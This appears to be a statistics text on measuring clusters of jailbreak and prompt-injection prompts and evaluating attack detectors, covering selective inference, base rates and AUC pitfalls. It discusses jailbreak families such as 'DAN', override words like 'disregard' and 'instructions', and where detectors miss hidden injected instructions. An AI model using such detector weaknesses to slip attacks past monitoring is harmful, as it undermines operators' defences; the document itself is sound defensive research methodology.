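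A stable clustering can still be wrong. In a typical bootstrap sample of the evenly spread lengths, the cut between short and long prompts would move by about ten words, for an overlap of roughly 0.98. The cut is stable because the middle of the range barely moves between samples. Wycik and colleagues call stability necessary but not sufficient, and warn that simple partitions are often very stable without being informative. They add a test of generalizability, in which a classifier is trained on the clusters from one part of the data and used to predict the clusters that the algorithm finds in the rest. That test would reveal clusters that depend on a few odd points, but the cut at 500 words would pass it easily.

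The result also depends on what the researcher varies. *Moving Past Single Metrics* (Miller and Alexander, 2025) reports three tests on 30,000 biographies of politically minded Twitter users. The first reclustered random 80% samples of the biographies, the second used random 80% samples of the embedding's 384 dimensions, and the third reclustered the full data with 100 new random seeds. Changing only the seed shows whether the algorithm finds the same clusters from different starting points, but not whether it would find them in other data.

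For adversarial prompts, resampling one prompt at a time is often too lenient a test. If 40 prompts are near-duplicates from a single template, each bootstrap sample will include about 25 of them, and they will form a cluster again. Resampling whole sources or families of near-duplicates tests whether a cluster depends on one of them.

Miller and Alexander also increased the number of clusters from 1 to 20 and tracked how the groups divided. For each cluster, they found the largest share of its members that came from a single cluster in the previous round, then averaged these shares. The average helps show whether groups persist or are reassembled from pieces each time. But it equals 1 by definition when the number of clusters goes from one to two, so high values at small numbers of clusters are weak evidence.

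### Agreement with independent labels

Labels that people assigned without seeing the clusters provide a check from outside the algorithm. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) compares the two groupings by looking at every pair of prompts. Let *R* be the share of pairs that both groupings treat alike, either by putting the two prompts together or by keeping them apart. If *p* is the share of pairs that the clusters put together and *q* the share that the labels put together, then chance alone would give an agreement of

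E = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

ARI = (R − E) / (1 − E)

An adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 1 means two groupings are identical, 0 is the average expected by chance, and negative values mean they agree less than expected by chance. The correction for chance has the same form as in Cohen's kappa.

In the invented dataset of 20 chatbot prompts, the role-play cluster held five attacks, the medicine cluster three attacks and four ordinary questions, and the writing cluster eight ordinary requests. Of the 190 pairs of prompts, 59 share a cluster and 94 share a label ("attack" or "ordinary"). Since 47 pairs share both and 84 share neither, *R* is (47 + 84) / 190, or 0.69. The agreement expected by chance, *E*, is 0.50, so the ARI is (0.69 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.38.

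If the researcher had labelled the prompts as role-play, medicine or writing, the same clusters would have had an ARI of 1. A low ARI can therefore mean that the clusters are arbitrary or that they capture a feature the labels leave out. Errors in the labels also lower the ARI, even if the clusters are right. A high ARI supports only the distinction that the labels draw. The labels must also be assigned independently of the clusters, because labels chosen after looking at a plot of the clusters would agree with them even if the clusters were arbitrary.

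### Comparison with data that have no clusters

A more direct check asks how good the score would look if there were nothing to find. The researcher simulates many datasets that resemble the real one in size and spread but contain no clusters, runs the complete pipeline on each, and records a score such as the average silhouette. With *B* simulated datasets, of which *r* score at least as high as the real data,

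p = (1 + r) / (1 + B)

If four of 99 simulated datasets reach the real score, *p* is 5/100, or 0.05. Simulated sets of evenly spread lengths would give silhouettes around 0.63, so the example's score of 0.63 would be unremarkable. If the real pipeline includes UMAP, the simulated data must go through it too, because UMAP can itself create clusters.

The answer depends heavily on what kind of simulated data represents "no clusters". If the researcher had simulated bell-shaped lengths instead of evenly spread ones, k-means with two clusters would have given an average silhouette of about 0.55. Her real score of 0.63 would have been higher than nearly every simulated score and looked like evidence of two types of prompt. The gap statistic, a well-known method of this kind, compares how tightly points lie around their cluster centres in real and simulated data. It has similar problems, and Wycik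 and colleagues cite research in which it greatly overestimated the number of clusters in cancer data.

Even with a good choice of simulated data, a small *p* only rules out that particular kind of structureless data. A dataset with 50 copies of one template would pass, as would one that mixes two languages. (A significance test between the finished clusters is no substitute, because the algorithm has already chosen groups that differ.)

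### The 131 jailbreak communities

Shen and colleagues reported that their 1,405 jailbreaks form 131 communities. They compared each pair of prompts by Levenshtein similarity rather than embeddings. This measure is based on the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other. They linked two prompts if the similarity exceeded 0.5, a threshold they chose after looking at the distribution of all similarities. This kept 0.457% of the possible links, or about 4,500 of 986,310. The Louvain algorithm then divided the network into communities with many links inside and few between them.

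The standard score for such a division is modularity:

Q = Σ [ L/m − (d/2m)² ]

The sum runs over the communities. *L* is the number of links inside a community, *d* is the total number of link ends attached to its members, and *m* is the number of links in the whole network. The first term is the share of links that fall inside the community, and the second is the share expected if the same links were placed at random. The researchers compared four algorithms:

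| Algorithm | Communities found | Modularity |
|---|---|---|
| Girvan–Newman | 127 | 0.803 |
| Greedy modularity | 130 | 0.843 |
| Louvain | 131 | 0.851 |
| LPC | 140 | 0.845 |

They chose Louvain because its modularity was highest. The comparison shows that this network has a strong community structure by this measure and that four methods divide it into similar numbers of communities, but not that the methods group the same prompts together. Suppose six prompts form a ring, each linked to its two neighbours. One algorithm might return {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and another {2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 1}. Both divisions have two communities and a modularity of 0.17, yet the ARI between them is −0.11, slightly worse than chance. Calculating the ARI between each pair of the four actual divisions would show how closely they agree.

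Agreement between the algorithms would not test the threshold, since all four worked on the same network. Keeping fewer than one link in 200 may break a network into disconnected pieces, which sensible algorithms will keep apart. Fragmentation also raises modularity. A network of seven disconnected pieces with equal numbers of links has a modularity of 0.86 if each piece counts as one community. Repeating the analysis at thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 would show how many of the 131 communities depend on the choice of 0.5.

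Edit distance also separates prompts by length. Under one common definition, similarity is one minus the number of edits divided by the length of the longer text, so two prompts cannot have a similarity above 0.5 if one is more than twice as long as the other. Prompts in the community that Shen and colleagues named "Basic" average 426 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), and those in "Advanced" average 934. The researchers attribute the difference to more sophisticated strategies in the second group. They may well be right, but the method would tend to separate prompts of such different lengths even if they used the same strategy.

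The communities are more convincing as families of copied text. People copy and adapt jailbreaks, and edit distance is good at finding adapted copies. The researchers also report that the larger communities spanned an average of seven sources and 24 accounts, while the small ones averaged only two of each. Part of this difference is to be expected, because a community with more prompts has more chances to appear in several places. Still, a text that recurs across platforms for months is a real object of study.

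These families may not all be separate attack strategies. The researchers named the 11 largest communities after reading them, with labels such as "Virtualization" and "Opposite". In four of the 11, the ten most characteristic keywords include "dan", the name of a well-known jailbreak character, so some communities may be versions of the same idea. Independent readers could label a sample of prompts by strategy without seeing the communities, and the ARI would measure how closely their labels match the communities.

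### A test against labels of attack technique

Damianakis and Psounis made this kind of comparison for prompt injection. Their classification, PIAtlas, sorts injections into six classes and 34 techniques by how the attacker constructs the text. They took 4,663 attack templates from 13 benchmarks and replaced the attacker's request in each with a placeholder, so that clusters could not simply reflect what attackers were asking for. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, then labelled each template with every technique it found, which produced 631 different combinations of labels.

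They clustered the templates in the full embedding space, without looking at the labels except to set the number of clusters. They used 33 because 33 techniques occur in these templates, a number that a researcher without labels would not have known. To score the clusters they used the ARI and a second measure, adjusted mutual information (AMI):

AMI = (MI − E[MI]) / (avg[H(U), H(V)] − E[MI])

Mutual information (MI) measures how much knowing a template's cluster reduces the uncertainty about its labels, and E[MI] is the value expected by chance. H(U) and H(V) are the uncertainty in the two groupings. Like the ARI, the AMI is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Damianakis and Psounis prefer the AMI here because many of the 631 combinations are rare, and because the ARI treats two templates as different even if their labels differ by only one technique.

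| Grouping | Silhouette | ARI | AMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| F2LLM embeddings, k-means | 0.091 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
| F2LLM with instruction, k-means | 0.122 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 embeddings, k-means | 0.088 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 embeddings, HDBSCAN | 0.403 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| By benchmark of origin | – | 0.23 | 0.40 |

A one-sentence instruction telling the embedding model F2LLM to represent a text's rhetorical strategy and ignore its topic raised the adjusted mutual information (AMI) from 0.36 to 0.51. HDBSCAN on embeddings from Qwen3, another embedding model, had the highest silhouette score in the study but agreed with the labels no better than chance. It had discarded 81% of the templates as noise, which makes the remaining clusters look clear, and the researchers caution that its silhouette score is not comparable with the others.

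The last row groups the templates by the benchmark they came from, without any clustering. It is an unusually good baseline, with an AMI of 0.40, because each benchmark reuses a few techniques. Clusters made with ordinary embeddings score lower. Clusters made with the instruction score higher, but part of their lead comes from one benchmark, ASB, whose 2,000 templates combine five wordings with 400 tool names. Without ASB, the AMI is 0.37 for these clusters and 0.32 for the baseline.

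The researchers also counted how often pairs of templates share a cluster. Within a benchmark, 48% of pairs with identical techniques share one, compared with 9% of pairs with different techniques, so the clusters follow technique there. Across benchmarks, the rate is 0.2% whether or not the techniques are the same, compared with 5% for pairs drawn at random. An analyst who used clusters to recognise a known technique in a new source would almost always fail. On this evidence, the strong claim does not hold, because the clusters are types of attack as particular benchmarks word them.

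Some of the disagreement may come from the labels. When the first author labelled 300 templates without seeing the model's answers, the author and the model assigned identical sets of techniques to only 56% of them. Damianakis and Psounis argue that the embeddings are the limiting factor, since two runs of the labelling model agreed closely with each other. But both runs can make the same mistakes, so the comparison with a person is more relevant. Even perfect clusters would score below 1 against labels this noisy.

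The researchers also published a two-dimensional map with ten clusters, on which technique appears to matter more. Within a benchmark, 98% of pairs of prompts with identical techniques share a cluster. The map is weaker evidence than the scores above, because they tried several ways of drawing it and kept the one that agreed best with the labels.

### Planted categories

A researcher can test a clustering pipeline by creating conversations whose categories are known and checking whether the pipeline recovers them, since real prompts come with no true grouping. Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio this way. They wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had a version of Claude invent narrower topics within each and then write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category, compared with 5% for random guessing, and its accuracy ranged from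 93% in Georgian to 95% in English.

The 94% comes from an easier task than discovering the categories. Clio formed its small clusters without help, but the researchers then gave it the 20 categories planted in the data and had it assign each cluster to the best fit. They also ran it without the categories and judged the results by eye. Most of its groups were sensible, but it put many conversations about geopolitics into a cluster on explaining complex topics and fixing technology problems. An ARI between the planted categories and the groups Clio made by itself would have measured how well it did on this harder task.

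Synthetic conversations are also likely to be tidier than real ones. A model given one narrow topic will tend to stick to it, whereas real users change the subject, so the 6% error rate could be higher on real conversations. Models from the same family wrote, summarised and sorted the conversations, so they may share habits that make the sorting easier. On a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, with 18 categories, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute the drop partly to overlapping categories and partly to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which affected both the summaries and the quality of the synthetic data. This result is more relevant to adversarial prompts, although its categories are still subjects, not attack strategies. All the test data also had planted categories, so the test can't show how often Clio would report groups where none exist.

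Evidence from outside the text can confirm that an individual cluster is real. Clio once grouped many requests from different accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single request broke the rules, but Anthropic staff examined the accounts and concluded that they were coordinated. Clio had not used the accounts' behaviour to form the cluster, so checking that behaviour was a far stronger test than rereading the prompts would have been.

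### Names written by a language model

Readers often see only the names of clusters, and language models now write many of these names. Miller and Alexander gave Google's Gemini the ten most frequent words and 20 randomly chosen biographies from each cluster, and asked for a descriptive name. A subgroup that makes up 5% of a cluster has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of being absent from a random sample of 20, so the name may not reflect it.

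When Gemini gave two clusters the same name, Miller and Alexander added numbers to tell them apart. The numbers keep a diagram readable, but a repeated name may mean the algorithm split one group in two, so it is worth comparing the clusters' contents before numbering them.

Tamkin and colleagues checked Clio's cluster titles against the contents of 183 clusters containing 5,904 conversations. Reviewers judged the title accurate for 99% of the clusters from ordinary traffic and 96% of those from conversations that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. On average, 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Because Clio clusters summaries, the reviewers also compared 200 summaries with the original conversations and found 96% accurate. Most errors were in summaries of long conversations on several topics, which tended to keep the more harmful requests and drop others.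 In a study of misuse, this could make mixed conversations look more uniformly harmful than they were.

This kind of review tests whether a title fits the cluster, but a vague title fits almost anything. The most common fault in the flagged clusters was a title that described the harm too generically. A stricter test would be to give people the titles and a shuffled set of prompts that the naming model had not seen, and ask them to match the two. If they can't tell which of two titles a prompt belongs under, the clusters don't support the distinction between those titles. It also helps to allow a cluster to have no descriptive name. Damianakis and Psounis named the clusters on their map after the most common techniques in each, but labelled one cluster of 503 templates "mixed".

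## When is a difference between clusters more than a product of the clustering?

A researcher who finds two clusters of prompts may want a significance test to show that they really differ. The usual test compares the clusters' average features and returns a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both clusters came from one population. If the clusters were formed using those same features, this p-value is almost always tiny, even when all the prompts came from one population.

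### One bell-shaped cloud cut in two

Suppose one feature of 100 prompts follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. K-means with two clusters cuts the curve near the middle and leaves about 50 prompts on each side. The lower half then averages about −0.80 and the upper half about 0.80, a difference of 1.60. If the researcher had split the prompts into two groups of 50 at random, the difference would have exceeded 0.4 only about 5% of the time.

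The ordinary t-test divides the difference by its estimated standard error:

t = 1.60 / (0.60 × √(1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 13

The standard deviation within each half is 0.60, which is below 1 because each half covers only part of the curve. With 100 prompts, a *t* of 13 gives a p-value of roughly 10⁻²³. More data make the error worse, because with 400 prompts *t* would be about 26.

The t-test compares the observed difference with the differences that would arise if the groups had been fixed before anyone saw the values. Here the algorithm put prompts in the upper group because their values were high, so a large difference was guaranteed.

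Gao, Bien and Witten (2022) demonstrated the problem in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* with 2,000 simulated datasets, each a single cloud of 100 points with two features. They split each dataset into three clusters using hierarchical clustering, which starts with every point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. An ordinary test on a random pair of the resulting clusters rejected the true hypothesis of no difference far too often. In later simulations by Chen and Gao (2026), in *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance*, an ordinary test at the 5% level wrongly rejected that hypothesis 85% to 100% of the time.

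### Why a second dataset does not help

Researchers usually avoid using data twice by finding a pattern in one dataset and testing it in another. Gao and colleagues found that this does not work for clusters. The bell curve shows why:

1. The researcher clusters the first dataset, and the cut falls near 0.
2. She collects 100 new prompts from the same population. They have no cluster labels yet.
3. She labels each new prompt by its features, so prompts below 0 join the lower cluster and the rest join the upper one. (Gao and colleagues gave each new point the label most common among its three nearest neighbours in the first dataset.)
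4. She compares the two groups of new prompts on the same feature. They average about −0.80 and 0.80 again, and *t* is again about 13.

The new prompts did not affect where the boundary was, but each prompt's own value still determined which side it fell on. Chen and Witten (2022) repeated the experiment with k-means in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, and it failed in the same way.

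When an algorithm cuts a single cloud of prompts in two at 0, the prompts above 0 do have higher values than the prompts below it. Cutting any cloud this way produces such a difference, so the difference is not evidence of a second group. A useful test needs a null hypothesis that remains true when an algorithm splits a single cloud.

### The selective p-value

Gao and colleagues assume that each point equals an underlying mean plus Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise. Their null hypothesis, the claim that the test may reject, is that the underlying means have the same average in both clusters. If all the points share one mean, the null hypothesis is true however the algorithm divides them.

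Their selective p-value compares the observed clusters only with datasets in which the algorithm would have found the same clusters:

p = P(D ≥ d | the algorithm returns these two clusters, and the rest of the data are as observed)

Here *d* is the observed distance between the two cluster averages, *D* is the distance in a random dataset where the null hypothesis is true, and the vertical bar means "given that". The first condition corrects for the algorithm's choice of groups. The second fixes everything except the distance: each point's position relative to its own cluster's average, the overall average of the two clusters, all points outside them, and the direction of the line joining the two averages. Fixing the positions removes unknown means from the calculation, and fixing the direction makes it feasible.

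The calculation moves the two clusters closer together or farther apart along that line and finds the distances at which the algorithm would still return the same clusters. In one example from Gao and colleagues, the observed distance was 4, and the algorithm returned the same clusters at any distance of at least 2.8 but not at shorter distances. The p-value is then the probability that the distance is at least 4, given that it is at least 2.8.

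Suppose two clusters have ten points each and two independent features whose noise has a known standard deviation of 1. For groups fixed in advance, the probability of a distance of at least *t* is exp(−2.5*t*²). If the observed distance is 1.8, the ordinary p-value is exp(−8.1), or 0.0003. If the algorithm returns these clusters only at distances of 1.6 or more, the selective p-value is exp(−8.1) / exp(−6.4), or 0.18. The selective p-value is much larger because the observed distance is only slightly above the minimum at which the algorithm returns these clusters.

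The test controls the selective type I error rate. Among datasets in which the null hypothesis is true and the algorithm returns the clusters in question, a test at the 5% level rejects that hypothesis no more than 5% of the time. The test has lower power, meaning it is less likely to detect a difference that exists, because the extra conditions discard some of the information in the data.

A rejection also doesn't prove that the prompts fall into separate types. If the underlying means lie along a continuum, its two halves have different averages, so the test can correctly reject even though there is no gap between them.

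### K-means, single features and several pairs

K-means needs a stricter condition. It reassigns points over many rounds, and a vast number of assignment sequences can produce the same final clusters. Chen and Witten therefore condition on every point's assignment in every round, which turns the calculation into a set of quadratic inequalities. Their p-value is the probability of a distance at least as large as the one observed, among datasets for which k-means would make the same assignments throughout. This controls the error rate but lowers the power further.

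Chen and Gao (2023), in *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering*, simulated datasets of 150 points with ten correlated features, only the first and last of which differed between two true groups. K-means recovered the groups imperfectly, and ordinary tests for a difference between the clusters gave p-values that were far too small for features with no true difference. Their selective test shifts the tested feature, along with the features correlated with it, and checks whether clustering still produces the same clusters. In 1,500 simulated datasets, its p-values for features with no true difference were correctly calibrated. A study that clustered prompts on a list of features and then reported a p-value for each feature would have the same problem if it used ordinary tests.

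Yun and He (2024), in *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering*, show how to test several pairs of clusters together. They warn that when a researcher picks a pair after looking at the data, such as the two closest clusters, the p-value must also account for that choice. A researcher who tests the pair that looks most separated on a plot therefore needs more than the basic selective test.

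### When the covariance is unknown

The covariance describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The tests above need it as an input, but it is unknown for real data. The 2026 paper by Chen and Gao shows that the obvious estimates err in opposite directions.

Estimating the covariance from the spread within clusters makes it too small, because k-means chooses clusters to minimise that spread. With this estimate and a single true group, the Chen–Witten test rejected 16.1% of true null hypotheses at the 5% level. Estimating the covariance from the spread of the whole dataset makes it too large when the groups really differ, because the gap between them is counted as ordinary variation. This controls false rejections, but in one simulation the test detected 18% of real differences, compared with 78% when it used the true covariance. Assuming that the features are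 uncorrelated gave false rejection rates of up to 69% when every pair of features had a correlation of 0.5.

Chen and Gao avoid this trade-off by not estimating the covariance. They redraw the points in the two clusters many times while holding the points' average and sample covariance fixed. They keep only the redraws in which the algorithm finds the same clusters, and calculate how often the clusters are at least as far apart as in the real data. The test rejected 5.7% of 900 true null hypotheses in the simulation with a single group, and detected 99% of the differences in the simulation with a real gap.

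The new test has a stricter null hypothesis, under which all points in both clusters share one underlying mean. Suppose half the prompts in cluster A have a mean of 0 and half a mean of 4, while all those in cluster B have a mean of 2. The clusters' averages are equal, so the older null hypothesis is true, but the new one is false. Rejecting the new one would therefore not show that A and B differ on average. According to Chen and Gao, how to test the older, weaker hypothesis when the covariance is unknown is an open problem.

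### How well the assumptions fit text embeddings

Chen and Gao also tried their test on embeddings of drug reviews. They took 100 reviews each of drugs for depression, birth control and acne, and used k-means to group them into three clusters. Each cluster had a different majority condition, which made up 91% to 98% of its reviews. For a case where they expected no difference, they split 75 negative reviews of birth control drugs into two clusters.

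| Clusters compared | Ordinary test | New test | Chen–Witten test, whole-dataset covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression and birth control | below 10⁻⁶⁶ | 0.005 | 0.15 |
| Depression and acne | below 10⁻⁶⁶ | 0.005 | 0.62 |
| Birth control and acne | below 10⁻⁶⁶ | 0.0005 | 0.97 |
| Two halves of the negative birth control reviews | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.14 | 0.30 |

In all four comparisons, the ordinary test found a difference, the Chen–Witten test found none, and the new test's results matched the labels. This is encouraging for the new test, but one non-significant result on one sample can't establish its false rejection rate for embeddings in general.

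The researchers had to compress the embeddings from 384 dimensions to 20, because the test requires the compared clusters to contain at least two more points than there are features. They calculated the compression from reviews they were not testing. Fitting UMAP to the prompts under test would be riskier, because UMAP places each point according to its neighbours, whereas the theory behind the test treats points as independent.

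Text embeddings are not exactly Gaussian. Many models, for example, scale every embedding to the same length, which puts all the points on a sphere. In simulations that used k-means, the new test tolerated heavy-tailed data, and its false rejection rate rose to at most 7.1% when 5% of the values were cut off at zero. After hierarchical clustering, heavy tails produced too many false rejections. Moderate departures from a Gaussian distribution may therefore do little harm with k-means, but a small p-value can still result from the non-Gaussian shape of data that contain no separate clusters.

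Near-duplicates are probably a bigger problem in adversarial-prompt datasets, because the test assumes independent points. Removing copies first would help.

The applications in these papers include gene expression, handwritten digits and drug reviews, but not adversarial prompts. It is unclear whether any study of adversarial prompts has used a selective test.

### Outcomes left out of the clustering

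It is often more useful to ask whether clusters differ in something that wasn't used to form them, such as whether the attacks succeeded. An ordinary test can be valid for this comparison. Chen and Gao (2023) note that a standard two-sample test works if the groups were chosen independently of the data being tested.

Suppose a researcher clusters 60 attack prompts by their text alone and gets two clusters of 30, with 15 successes in one and 6 in the other. In a permutation test, she keeps the clusters fixed, shuffles the 21 successes and 39 failures among the 60 prompts, and records how often the clusters differ by at least nine successes. That happens in about 3% of all possible shuffles, so the p-value is about 0.03. The test doesn't assume Gaussian data. It also needs no correction for the clustering, because the clusters depend only on the text, which doesn't change when she shuffles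 the outcomes.

A permutation test requires the outcomes to be interchangeable if success is unrelated to the clusters. Near-duplicates violate this, because copies of a template tend to succeed or fail together. If 60 attacks came from six templates, three in each cluster, the researcher should shuffle whole templates. There are only 20 ways to assign three of six templates to the first cluster, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10.

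The outcome can also influence the clustering without the researcher noticing. If she embeds whole conversations instead of prompts, refusals will tend to resemble one another and form their own cluster. A difference in success rates between clusters would then be as circular as the split bell curve. The same applies if she uses the success results to decide which prompts to keep or which embedding model to use.

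A valid difference in success rate between clusters shows that the text features are related to success, but not that the clusters are natural groups. In the earlier example of evenly spread prompt lengths, suppose the success rate rises steadily from 10% for the shortest prompts to 50% for the longest. The two clusters would then have success rates of about 20% and 40%, even though the rate doesn't jump at the cut between them.

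The ordinary p-value is invalid if a researcher chooses the number of clusters to make the outcome differ between them. If she tries every number from 2 to 10 and reports the one with the smallest p-value, she has run nine tests. If the tests were independent, the probability of getting at least one p-value below 0.05 by chance would be 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. The actual probability is probably lower because the nine clusterings overlap, but it is well above 5%.

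She can fix this by choosing the number of clusters from the text alone, or by including the search in the permutation test. For each shuffle, she tests all nine clusterings and records the smallest p-value, then calculates how often these values are at least as small as the smallest one from the real data. She can also assign prompts from a second dataset to the chosen clusters by their text and compare success rates. This works because a new prompt's success doesn't affect which cluster it is assigned to, but a second dataset doesn't solve the problem when she is testing the features used for clustering.

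## How often is a flagged prompt really an attack?

There are two main kinds of detector. An anomaly detector scores how unusual a prompt is compared with a reference collection, usually of ordinary prompts, and needs no examples of attacks. A classifier learns from labelled examples to separate known attacks from ordinary prompts. With either kind, most flagged prompts can be false alarms even if the detector's published error rates are low.

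### Unusual prompts and malicious prompts

Perplexity, a common anomaly score, measures how poorly a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ )

Here pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to the *i*-th of the text's *N* tokens. If every token had a probability of 0.1, the perplexity would be 10. Attacks that contain strings of random-looking characters have a very high perplexity, but so do error logs, product codes and text in a language that is rare in the model's training data. A role-play story in fluent English has a low perplexity, regardless of what it asks for.

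Another anomaly score is the distance between a prompt's embedding and the centre of the reference collection. It has the same weakness, because a request for a dangerous synthesis may lie among thousands of school chemistry questions. What counts as unusual also depends on the reference. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, use known attacks as the reference, so their detector raises an alarm when incoming attacks resemble no catalogued method and does not test whether a prompt is harmless.

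Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested their classifiers on 872 harmless, security-related prompts selected from public collections. The best classifier wrongly flagged about a third of them. In the simplest classifier, the words that counted most towards "attack", apart from very common words, included "system", "disregard" and "instructions". Such terms appeared in 198 of the harmless prompts.

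A classifier can also be confident that an attack is harmless. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) set the thresholds of three released classifiers for a 1% false positive rate on one dataset, then tested them on others. The classifiers assigned the attacks they missed an average attack probability of 0.01 or less, so slightly lower thresholds would have caught few of them. All three were poor at detecting instructions that were hidden in a document and changed the model's output without any harmful wording, such as an instruction to reply in emoji.

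### Base rates

The base rate, π, is the share of all incoming prompts that are attacks. Precision depends on it:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks, and its detector has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.01. It flags 900 attacks and 9,990 of the 999,000 ordinary prompts, so its precision is 900/10,890, or 8.3%. On a balanced test set with 1,000 prompts of each kind, the same detector would flag 900 attacks and 10 ordinary prompts, for a precision of 98.9%.

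| Share of attacks | Example | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | balanced test set | 98.9% |
| 9.3% | the forum collection of Shen and colleagues | 90% |
| 1.75% | the *ToxicChat* log | 62% |
| 0.1% | the invented service | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | a service with fewer attacks | 0.9% |

A flag with 8.3% precision is still informative because it raises the probability of an attack from 0.1% to 8.3%. Whether that is good enough depends on how the flag is used. An analyst who reads the flagged prompts will find one attack in every 12, which may be worth the time, but a system that blocks them automatically will block 11 harmless prompts for each attack.

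Shire and Kim made this calculation for a classifier with an F1 score above 0.98 on its test set. F1 combines precision and TPR, and its maximum is 1. With nine ordinary prompts per attack, the classifier's precision would be 89.3%, but with 999 per attack, it would be 7.0%. They call the second ratio realistic, but ratios differ between services. *ToxicChat* had about 56 other prompts per jailbreak, although that figure covers only jailbreaks, not prompt injections.

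The FPR can also differ between services because it depends on which ordinary prompts people send. That classifier flagged about 1.3% of the harmless prompts in its main test set, but a third of the harmless prompts about security. If 5% of a service's harmless prompts were about security, the overall FPR would be about 2.9%, and precision at 999 harmless prompts to one attack would fall from 7.0% to about 3.3%.

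Because the base rate is rarely known, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on detecting impersonation, recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of base rates. It also suggests checking only at high-value decision points, where attacks make up a larger share of the detector's inputs. For an AI assistant, that might be just before it sends money. Lowering the FPR also improves precision. In the million-prompt example, an FPR of 0.1% with the same TPR would raise precision to 47%.

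### What the area under the ROC curve hides

A detector's TPR and FPR depend on its threshold. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots TPR against FPR across all thresholds, and researchers often summarise it by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation, and it does not depend on the base rate.

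The AUC gives equal weight to every part of the FPR axis, so the range from 0 to 1%, where a usable detector has to operate, makes up only a hundredth of the width. Consider two invented detectors:

- Detector A gives 80% of attacks a higher score than any ordinary prompt, and scores the rest at random.
- Detector B's TPR rises in a straight line from 0 to 100% as the FPR goes from 0 to 20%.

Detectors A and B both have an AUC of 0.90. At a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%, A catches 80% of attacks and B catches 0.5%. Among a million prompts that include 1,000 attacks, A would catch about 800 attacks and B about five, and each detector would also flag 999 harmless prompts.

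*PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) reports a milder case among real prompt-injection detectors. The detectors date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures illustrate the measurement rather than how well current detectors perform.

| Detector | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.05% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
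| PromptShield | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

PromptGuard has a much higher AUC than InjecGuard but catches fewer attacks at an FPR of 1%. It catches more at 0.1% and fewer again at 0.05%, so a claim that one detector is better at low FPR needs to state the exact rate. The changes at the strictest settings may be partly due to chance, because if half of the test set's roughly 24,000 prompts were harmless, an FPR of 0.05% would correspond to six false flags. PromptShield, the researchers' own detector, had an advantage because they trained it on data they built for the same benchmark, with some of the same attack templates in different wording.

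If one in 1,000 prompts were an attack, PromptShield's precision would be 9% at an FPR of 1%, 40% at 0.1% and 49% at 0.05%. Lowering the FPR from 0.1% to 0.05% would add nine points of precision but lose 18 points of TPR. The AUC of 0.998 does not show this tradeoff.

A precision-recall curve shows the trade-off between precision and TPR. A detector with random scores has a precision equal to the base rate at every threshold, so the curve makes it obvious when attacks are rare. But the curve applies only to the mix of prompts in the test set. The classifier whose precision Shire and Kim put at 7.0% has an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.9985 on their test data. To describe a real service, a researcher has to recalculate the curve with that service's base rate.

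Other averages have similar problems. Calibration error is the average gap between a detector's predicted probabilities and how often attacks occur. Biswas reports an error of 0.06 for one detector on 60 attacks and 778 ordinary documents, but 0.91 on the attacks alone. Attacks made up 7% of the set, so failing to recognise nearly all of them could add only about 0.07 to the overall error.

The TPR at a fixed low FPR avoids these problems if the researcher sets the threshold in advance. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) sets it on the same harmless prompts that it uses for the evaluation, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors. Jacob and colleagues did the same and later recommended using separate validation data. *SALLIE* (2026) does so: it requires an FPR of at most 0.1% on validation data, then reports the FPR and the miss rate on new test data. The validation set also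 has to be large. Biswas set each threshold so that 1% of 399 harmless prompts would exceed it, which means that about four prompts determined where it fell. (A threshold can also fail on prompts from a new dataset, even if the researcher chose it properly.)

### Conformal p-values

A raw anomaly score of, say, 7.3 has no meaning by itself. A conformal p-value turns it into a probability by ranking it among the scores of ordinary prompts that the detector did not see in training. If higher scores mean more unusual prompts, and *n* held-out prompts have scores s₁ to sₙ, the p-value of a new prompt with score *s* is

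p = (1 + number of held-out scores ≥ s) / (n + 1)

If four of 999 held-out prompts score at least as high as the new one, *p* is 5/1,000, or 0.005. With n held-out prompts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so 99 prompts cannot give a p-value below 0.01.

The formula requires exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the scores is the same in any order. Under this assumption, the score of an ordinary new prompt from the same source as the held-out prompts is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, so the probability of a p-value of 0.01 or less is at most 1%. This holds for any scoring method. A poor one makes the test miss attacks but does not produce extra false alarms.

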